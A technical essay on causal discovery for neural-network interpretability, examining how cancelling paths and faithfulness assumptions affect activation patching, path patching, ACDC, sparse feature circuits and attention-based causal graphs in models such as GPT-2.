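With n variables, the method needs n interventions in step 1 and at most n(n − 1)/2 in step 2. For a network, we can skip step 1 and begin with every pair that the wiring allows. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, so there are 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

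### How much weaker the assumption is

A finite-sample version of the assumption requires that shifting a variable move each most immediate child by at least λ times the size of the shift. In a linear model, this holds exactly when every coefficient is at least λ in absolute value. If the coefficients are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, each has probability λ of being smaller than that, so the share of models that violate the assumption is at most λ times the number of arrows.

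The ten-node bipartite graph discussed earlier has 16 arrows. At λ = 0.001, the new condition fails for at most 1.6% of parameter values, while strong faithfulness fails for at least 64%. The comparison is rough, because λ is a threshold on effects in the new condition and on correlations in strong faithfulness. But the new condition does not depend on the curved surfaces where large coefficients cancel.

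Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows each. They drew 1,000 samples without intervention and 1,000 for each intervention, which reset a variable to random values centred δ noise standard deviations from zero. With weights between −1 and 1 and interventions of strength δ = 10 that could hold any number of variables fixed, the method made about four errors (missing, extra or reversed arrows) per graph. At δ = 1, it did no better than PC with its arrows oriented by interventions, or than IGSP, which searches over causal orders. Both of these methods also use independence tests.

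A second experiment used weights between −0.1 and 0.1, a range meant to make cancellation likely. The two comparison methods made about 15 to 19 errors, while the new method made about 6 at δ = 5 and 4 or 5 at δ = 10.

I don't think this second result is much evidence about cancellation, so the case for robustness to cancellation depends on the proof. A direct effect can be as large as 0.1, but a path with one intermediate variable contributes at most 0.01, so indirect paths can rarely cancel a direct effect of typical size. A simpler explanation for the result is that a correlation of 0.05 is hard to detect in 1,000 samples, where the standard error is about 0.03. With the same coefficient, an intervention of ten standard deviations produces a shift of half a standard deviation, which is easy to detect.

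The number of variables that an experimenter can manipulate at once also matters. If it is only one, A → B → C looks the same as that chain with an extra arrow from A to C. To tell whether two variables are directly connected, the experimenter must block all the other paths between them. In a bipartite graph with 64 nodes, this means holding 62 hidden units fixed, which would be hopeless with genes but takes one forward pass in a network. When the experimenter can't manipulate enough variables at once, the known-order test can remove some of the remaining false arrows. With this test and at most two variables manipulated at once, the method made roughly four to six errors for weight ranges of at least ±0.5 and δ of at least 5, about half as many as either alternative.

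### Comparing runs on the same input

A network also allows a more sensitive comparison than the one in these simulations, because the experimenter can run the same input with and without the intervention and subtract the results. If the network has no randomness, any difference beyond rounding error comes from the intervention. This comparison doesn't require thousands of samples or a shift of ten standard deviations.

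Paired runs can also find arrows that violate intervention-immediacy faithfulness. In the exclusive-or example, setting X to 1 leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, so Y is not in the change set, although X affects Y along a single path. But flipping X on any one input flips Y, so a pair of runs on that input shows the effect.

*Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) gives a harder case, produced by a similar kind of averaging. Three recorded variables form a chain x → y → z. A hidden variable u affects x and z, and a hidden variable v affects y and z. The question is whether x also has a direct arrow to z.

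Eberhardt first gives two models, one with an arrow from x to z and one without, that produce identical data in passive observation and in every experiment on a single variable. Both models are faithful, so canceling effects do not explain the match. Setting x and y together distinguishes the models. With y set to 1, changing x from 0 to 1 raises the probability that z = 1 from 0.7775 to 0.8 in the first model and leaves it at 0.8 in the second.

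A third model has the arrow but matches the model without it in every possible experiment on x, y and z. Its probabilities that z = 1, with y set to 1, are:

| u | v | x = 0 | x = 1 | Effect of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.825 | +0.025 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.775 | −0.025 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.700 | −0.100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.900 | +0.100 |

The four combinations of u and v are equally likely, so the effects average to zero. When y is set to 0, x has no effect. Only someone who also controls u and v can find the arrow. *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (2024) later characterised which structures with hidden variables remain indistinguishable even under very powerful experiments.

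In a network, u and v would be either properties of the input or activations that the graph omits, and running the same input twice holds both fixed. So Eberhardt's third model matters mainly when researchers average signed effects over many prompts, which can hide an arrow that is visible on each prompt. *AtP* reduces this risk by taking the absolute value of the estimated effect on each pair of prompts before averaging.

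If the model is linear, experiments that each set one variable are enough to identify the graph, just as they were enough to find the direct effect of X1 on X3 earlier. Eberhardt cites a proof that this holds for linear models in general, even with hidden common causes and without assuming faithfulness. For nonlinear models with hidden common causes, identifying the graph of N variables can take N experiments, some of which set all but one variable.

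### Activation patching and path patching

Interpretability researchers already run both kinds of experiment. In *activation patching*, they replace a component's output with its output on another prompt and let everything downstream recompute. In *path patching*, they replace only what one component passes to another. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains the difference with a diagram in which A affects B both directly and through C. Patching the node A gives its total effect on B, and patching the edge from A to B gives its direct effect. The trained example has the same structure, so activation patching gives 0 for A in that example and path patching gives −1.

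*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two structures that ordinary patching cannot separate. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Path patching distinguishes the two by revealing the direct connection from A to the output.

The test works only if the other components stay frozen, as in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024). *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses path patching without freezing and notes that this version does not establish direct communication between two heads. If a sender's paths to a receiver cancel, this version detects no effect of the sender on the receiver.

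ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, patches edges one at a time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it starts at the output, works backwards, and deletes an edge if patching it changes the chosen measure by less than a threshold τ. If the trained example has A = S = 0 on the original prompt and A = 1, S = 0 on the other, patching the edge from A to the output changes the output by −1. Patching either the edge from A to h or the edge from h to the output changes it by +1. ACDC would therefore keep all three edges at any threshold below 1, whereas PC would delete one.

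Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in real language models. *AtP* computed the ratio of direct to total effect for nodes that its fast approximation had missed. Of the three most notable nodes recovered by its correction, GradDrop, one had no direct effect, and the other two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. If the total effect has the same sign as the direct effect, indirect paths offset about 81% and 92% of the direct effect in these two nodes. GradDrop ignores the gradient through one layer at a time, which is equivalent to holding that layer's contribution at its original value.

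### Why single patches are not enough

Several single patches can be enough to infer the direct effect in a linear model, but this inference fails without linearity. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show why in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Patching A lets h recompute, and patching h leaves A at its original value. These experiments cover only two lines in the plane of possible values for A and h, so they cannot detect any term that is zero on both.

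In the trained example, let A and h both be 0 on the original prompt, and compare two possible mechanisms:

o = h − A

o = h − A − A·(h − A)

In both mechanisms, patching A to 1 makes h equal to 1 and gives an output of 0, and patching h to 1 gives an output of 1. But if we set A to 1 while holding h at 0, the first mechanism gives −1 and the second gives 0. Single patches on this prompt are not enough to predict which output we would get.

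Kadu and colleagues calculated that single patches miss 30% of the dimensions of possible mechanisms with two components and 71% with five. This calculation covers polynomials of degree up to three and components with linear connections. They also examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of those runs, the interaction predicted by the connection was more than ten times as visible, measured by mean square, when they patched both components together.

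The interaction may be small. In the circuit for the Mary-and-John task, Kadu and colleagues changed an upstream head while controlling the output of a name-mover head. The name mover's effect on the answer changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A direct effect measured at one setting therefore seems to carry over to others on that edge. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was unresolved.

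Other measurements depend much more on the state of the rest of the network. For one name-mover head, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring its original output in a run on a corrupted prompt raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting its output in a normal run lowered it by only 0.294. The effects of individual heads also aren't additive. Ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.8.

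### The cost of testing every pair

Testing every pair is feasible for a few thousand pairs of attention heads, but not for individual neurons. *AtP* counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ pairs. Holding many activations fixed takes little compute, but running so many separate tests takes a lot, and repeating each test with the other components held at different values takes even more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider an exact search over combinations intractable for current models.

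Discarding components with small effects first saves effort but can miss those whose paths cancel. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends a workflow of this kind, which starts with coarse patches, moves to finer ones, and ends with path patching to see which components interact. A component whose paths cancel has no total effect, so this workflow would discard it before path patching, the only step that could find it. It would be safer to choose some pairs of components at random, or to screen with estimates that hold one layer fixed at a time, as GradDrop does.

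### Activations that no input produces

Holding h fixed while changing A can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. In the trained example, raising A by 1 with h fixed gives the same state as an ordinary input with A higher by 1 and S lower by 1. If S never varied by more than 0.1, no input would produce that state. A linear network would still respond to the change in A in the same way, but training does not constrain how a nonlinear network behaves in such a state.

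A causal arrow found only in states that no input produces does not help explain the network's ordinary behaviour, though it may still predict what happens when someone ablates a component. Taking replacement values from real inputs helps, but two real values can still form a combination that no input produces. Replacing an activation with its average has a more basic problem, because the average itself may be an activation that no input produces, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out.

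Smaller changes keep activations closer to their natural states, and with paired runs the changes can be very small. But small changes can miss real connections. An attention weight already close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to a slight change in its inputs, even if substituting the value from another prompt would change it completely. So it makes sense to try changes of several sizes and to check whether the resulting activations resemble any that occur on real inputs.

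### Compensation

*Information Flow Routes* (2024) lists self-repair among the shortcomings of activation patching, along with results that depend on the choice of contrasting prompts. Path patching avoids much of the self-repair, because frozen components cannot compensate for a loss. The experimenter must also freeze the layer normalisation scale, since it can offset a loss too.

Freezing every other component at its original value can also hide an arrow, because a backup that is dormant on ordinary inputs stays dormant and shows no effect on the output. To find the arrow, the experimenter has to disable the main component and then patch the backup. Disabling the main component can also change the sign of the backup's effect. One backup head in the Mary-and-John circuit lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact network, but raised it by 0.24 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated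 the name movers. A graph with one fixed coefficient per arrow cannot represent both effects.

### Variables chosen wrongly

Interventions can establish arrows only between the variables that someone has chosen, and a bad choice can reverse an arrow. Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, give an example in which U1 causes U2, with U2 = U1 + noise. Suppose a researcher records U2 and the difference D = U2 − U1 without knowing that D is a mixture. Two interventions, each of which raises its target by 1, have these effects:

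| True target | Change in U2 | Change in D |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | +1 | 0 |
| U2 | +1 | +1 |

The researcher would interpret the first intervention as one on U2, because nothing else in the record changes, and the second as one on D that also affects U2. The second intervention's target then seems to cause the first's, although the true arrow runs the other way. The original model satisfies interventional faithfulness, so the error comes only from the mixing.

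The same could happen if someone edits a concept in the prompt and records features that mix several concepts. Overwriting a feature directly avoids the confusion about targets, but the resulting arrow describes the mixture rather than any individual concept in it.

Leaving a variable out of a causal graph can hide an arrow between the variables that remain. Eberhardt discusses Woodward's definition of a direct cause, under which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y while interventions hold all the other variables in the chosen set fixed. If the set contains A, h and the output, A is a direct cause of the output. If it contains only A and the output, there is no other variable to hold fixed, so A's direct effect and its effect through h cancel in every experiment, and A does not count as a cause at all. Adding h to the graph would reveal the connection, but experiments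 on A and the output alone would give no sign that h is missing.

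## Methods that draw graphs from activations and what each assumes

Researchers already publish causal graphs of trained networks. A method relies on faithfulness only where it treats a missing dependence as evidence that there is no edge, so whether it needs the assumption depends on how it decides which edges to draw. The earlier trained example, with h = A + S and output o = h − A, is a useful test case because A affects the output along two paths that cancel.

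### Independence tests on attention weights

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, apply constraint-based discovery to attention weights and explicitly assume faithfulness. The nodes of their graph are the tokens of a single input, such as the words of a film review, and every input gets its own graph. Their method, ABCD, has three steps:

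1. Run the input through the network and take the attention matrix M of the last attention layer. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that token i gives to token j, and each row sums to 1.
2. Treat M·Mᵀ as the covariance matrix of the tokens. This assumes that the vectors that attention combines are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Compute partial correlations from this matrix and pass them to an algorithm that, like FCI, allows for hidden common causes.

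Rohekar and colleagues justify their method by analogy with linear causal models. In such a model, a matrix lists the total effect of each variable on every other, summed over all directed paths, and they interpret the attention matrix as this matrix. An attention weight of zero then means only that the effects along these paths sum to zero, which can happen even if an arrow connects the two variables.

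Under this interpretation, an ordinary attention pattern implies cancellation. Suppose each token after the first divides its attention equally between itself and the token before it. Up to a rescaling of the rows, the total effect is then 1 from token 1 to token 2, 1 from token 2 to token 3, and 0 from token 1 to token 3. The linear model with these total effects is the running example, with coefficients 1, 1 and −1. In a longer input, each token would have direct effects of alternately 1 and −1 on all later tokens, and the paths from it to any token beyond the next would cancel. Real attention weights are never exactly zero, so the cancellation would be approximate, but a test could easily fail to detect the remaining effect.

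ABCD would find tokens 1 and 3 uncorrelated, delete the edge between them, and point two arrowheads at token 2. Knowing the order of the tokens does not prevent the deletion. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to GPT models, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and builds the graph one token at a time. But the adapted method still tests pairs without conditioning on the tokens in between, so it would delete the same edge.

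Since token 3 cannot cause token 2, the arrowhead at token 2 would then indicate a hidden common cause. This fits the attention layer, where the outputs for tokens 2 and 3 both depend on token 2's input and neither depends on the other's output. But a hidden common cause contradicts the linear model used to justify the method. The correlations fit both graphs, and the faithfulness assumption determines which one the algorithm returns.

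To validate the 2023 method, Rohekar and colleagues used it to look for the smallest set of words whose masking changes the label a classifier gives a film review. In reviews of 60 tokens, their sets averaged 3.5 tokens, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods based on raw attention weights. Masking is an intervention, so it can confirm that the chosen words affect the label without assuming faithfulness, but it doesn't test individual arrows in the graph.

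The 2024 study used networks trained on Othello and chess games, and tested them on sequences of random legal moves. It scored each graph by how clearly the p-values separated dependence from independence. The networks were more likely to continue with a legal move when the score was high. The difference in score between legal and illegal continuations was significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves when all the independence tests were included, but only for sequences of 20 moves with pairwise correlations alone. But cancelling paths produce the same p-values as a true independence, so a wrongly deleted edge would not lower the score.

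### Graphs fitted to features and concepts

Meherab and colleagues build causal concept graphs by minimising squared error plus a penalty on arrows, so path cancellation need not mislead their method. In the running example with a12 = a23 = 1 and a13 = −1, the true graph leaves an error of 1 for each variable, or 3 in total. PC's wrong graph, X1 → X2 ← X3, leaves 1 + ½ + 2 = 3.5. At the penalty weight Meherab and colleagues use, the true graph's three arrows add only 0.06 to its total, so their method would keep the edge that PC deletes.

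But both graphs can produce exactly the same data, so the method must rely on another assumption to choose between them, in this case that every variable has the same noise variance. Changing a variable's units can break this assumption. If we double all values of X1, the error of the true graph rises to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, while a graph that makes X1 an effect of the other two variables has an error of about 4.8. Autoencoder features have no natural units, because doubling a feature's activation and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

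Meherab and colleagues validate their graphs with a "causal fidelity score". They measure how much a feature's downstream neighbours change when the feature is set to zero, and compare the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows to 20 random ones. The graphs score 5.65 on average, against 1.03 for random selection. However, they calculate these changes from the fitted equations and never run GPT-2 with the feature removed. Many random features have no outgoing arrows in the fitted graph, so they have no effect in the equations, which raises the score. I give this score little weight as evidence about the network, because a graph with wrong arrows could score equally well.

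In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) run a constraint-based algorithm on concepts that a language model reports, without using its activations. The model classifies texts, names concepts that distinguish the classes, and labels each text with the classes that each concept supports. It then rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time, which gives the algorithm more varied data. The algorithm allows cycles but still needs a version of faithfulness to infer missing arrows from independences.

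More varied texts can reveal that an independence holds only for a particular mix of inputs. But the method rejects a rewrite if more than one or two concepts change besides the intended one. Changing a concept that influences many others would often change those too, so this rule may discard evidence for the arrows the algorithm is meant to find. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues report that a node's inferred parents predict it better than other sets of concepts do, which is evidence of association but does not establish the direction of the arrows.

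### Correlation between adjacent layers

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of features in Gemma 2 2B that represent a concept such as China or a relation such as "capital city" (*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*). For each prompt, they selected the features that ranked among the five most active in their layer at one or more tokens. They joined two features in adjacent layers if their correlation across the prompt's tokens exceeded 0.9, and dropped features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. Finally, they ablated each connected group and measured the change in the next-token probabilities.

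Drawing an edge because of a high correlation doesn't require faithfulness, but it does require ruling out common causes. The prompts about capitals have only about 30 words. Two features that fire equally strongly on the word "China" and nowhere else have a correlation of 1, whether or not one feeds into the other.

A missing edge is even less informative, because the threshold can remove an edge when its effect is only partly cancelled. Suppose X1 has variance 1 and X3 = X1 + noise, where the noise has variance 0.1. Their correlation is 0.95. A second path that offsets 40% of the effect lowers the correlation to 0.88, which is below the threshold, so the edge is removed. If X1 has no other edges, X1 is removed too. This could happen in practice because the opposition between neighbouring layers described earlier also occurs in Gemma models. The method also leaves out inhibiting connections,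 because it only counts positive correlations.

The evidence for whole groups is much better. Deng and colleagues suppressed the group for one country and amplified the group for another, using prompts with new wording. The model then gave the second country's capital, currency or language 96% of the time. In tests with verbs, switching the verb succeeded 48% of the time, and switching the operation, such as from past tense to synonym, succeeded 23% of the time. These experiments do not depend on the edges within a group being correct.

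### Gradients and ablations

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build graphs from the estimated effects of interventions:

1. Add the features of sparse autoencoders, and the autoencoders' errors, to the network's computation graph as nodes.
2. Take pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each node, use gradients to estimate how the model's preference between "is" and "are" would change if the node took its value from the other prompt.
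3. Average these effects over the pairs and keep the nodes whose average is large in absolute value.
4. Score the edges between the remaining nodes in a similar way. If an edge bypasses intermediate nodes, subtract the influence that passes through them.

In the trained example, let A be 0 on one prompt and 1 on the other, with S = 0 on both. The scores are then:

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
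| Node A | direct effect plus effect through h: −1 + 1 | 0 |
| Node h | effect on the output | 1 |
| Edge A → h | effect on the output through h | 1 |
| Edge A → output | total effect minus effect through h: 0 − 1 | −1 |

Step 4 would find both of A's arrows, but step 3 has removed A. Replacing the gradient estimate with an actual overwrite of A would not help, because the total effect is zero either way. The filter in step 3 therefore requires a version of interventional faithfulness, in which every node that matters has a detectable total effect on the output. The circuit faithfulness score would not reveal that A is missing, just as it did not reveal that X1 was missing from the circuit in the running example.

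In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while a comparable method needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora and colleagues later closed most of this gap by measuring neurons before the layer's output projection and using a different gradient method. They also compared two ways of scoring the edge between a pair of neurons. One measures the direct effect by stopping gradients at the neuron blocks in between, while the other measures the total effect by letting them through. For the edge from A to the output in the trained example, the direct-effect score is −1 and the total-effect score is 0.

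The direct score worked better in their experiments, reaching over 80% circuit faithfulness with 10% of the candidate edges. Cancellation may not be the reason, since a total-effect score also adds an unnecessary edge from a to c in a chain a → b → c. Arora and colleagues score edges only among the 1,000 neurons with the highest node scores, so a neuron like A would probably be excluded before any edges are scored.

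In their case study of questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues use a stricter filter, keeping only neurons whose score is at least 0.5% of the total for the leading answers. This excludes neurons that work against those answers. The gradient calculation treats attention weights as fixed, so a neuron that affects only where a head attends gets no edge for that effect. Even so, the graph helped predict the effects of interventions. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 of the selected neurons into six groups, and steering five of the six changed the model's top answer as expected.

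A node can also seem unimportant because other features carry the same information. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that respond to a single word. This significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 layers they tested across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. But with LlamaScope autoencoders, the word's rank recovered to within a factor of two of the original in 96% to 98% of cases. A feature may therefore pass or fail an ablation-based filter depending on which autoencoder found it.

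### Cutting connections

Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, work backwards from one class of an image classifier. They cut the connection from each unit in the last hidden layer to the class score, and use a t-test at the 5% level to check whether the score changes on average over images of that class. They call the unit "critical" if the score falls and "harmful" if it rises. In the next layer down, they cut all of a unit's connections to the critical units at once, and so on towards the input.

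This procedure can miss cancelling paths. Suppose h1 = S + A and h2 = S − A, the class score is their average, and S is positive on average. If A averages zero, h1 and h2 are both critical, because cutting either one lowers the average score. But cutting A's connections to both at once leaves the score unchanged on every image, so the graph omits A.

In other networks, the method finds only one of the two paths. In a network where o = h − A, for example, suppose A is positive on average and reaches the output both through h and through a unit of its own. Cutting that unit raises the score, so the method classifies it as harmful and stops following it. Cutting A's connection to h lowers the score, so the method adds A → h → output to the graph. In the graph, A therefore appears to raise the output, although its total effect is zero.

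Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues tested reliability by repeating the analysis 1,000 times, weakening connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them. Between 98% and 100% of the nodes appeared in every run. A cancellation would be just as stable, because weakening both of A's connections by the same factor, like cutting them, leaves the score unchanged.

The methods therefore need different assumptions before anyone can take a missing edge to mean that there is no direct influence:

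| Method | What cancelling paths do to the graph | Assumption behind a missing edge |
|---|---|---|
| Independence tests on attention or concepts | remove an edge and may create false arrowheads | faithfulness |
| Least-squares graph of features | no harm if the assumption holds | linear effects, equal noise variances, no hidden common causes |
| Coactivation graph | remove an edge and perhaps a node | every direct influence produces a correlation above 0.9 |
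| Feature and neuron circuits | remove a node | every relevant node has a large total effect on the output |
| Cutting connections | remove a node or one of its paths | effects do not cancel across the connections cut together, or average out over images |

### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make causal claims stronger than their evidence. They sort claims by Pearl's "ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactuals, and use a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If activations in some layer predict refusal, the layer contains information about it, but the model may not use that information. If changing those activations changes the refusal rate, they have a causal effect on refusal under the tested conditions, but other mechanisms may also contribute. A counterfactual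 claim concerns a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it answered.

According to Joshi and colleagues, evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. Causal discovery infers the effects of interventions from associations, so it needs extra assumptions, and faithfulness is one of them. Joshi and colleagues accept such assumptions but want researchers to state them, along with the hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish. In the running example with Gaussian noise, those hypotheses would include both the true graph and the wrong one that PC returns.

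I think they are too pessimistic about one kind of counterfactual. They say that claims about what a model would have output on the same prompt, had someone intervened, are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But if the claim is about a specified change to a specified activation, we can check it with the paired runs described earlier. Their concern still applies to claims about concepts such as honesty, where it is unclear which activations to change.

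Joshi and colleagues also discuss a rival approach, pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers judge methods by measurable results instead of by whether the methods explain the model. By that standard, the circuits of Marks and colleagues succeeded. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted the label. A person then inspected the circuit and removed features that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

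Cancelling paths matter even to someone who only wants a useful edit. Suppose h = A + S and o = h − A, where A stands for gender and a separate feature carries A directly to the output. The two A terms cancel, so the output does not depend on gender. If an editor deletes the feature labelled "gender", the output becomes o = h = A + S, which does depend on gender. The editor could have predicted this from a graph with both of A's paths.
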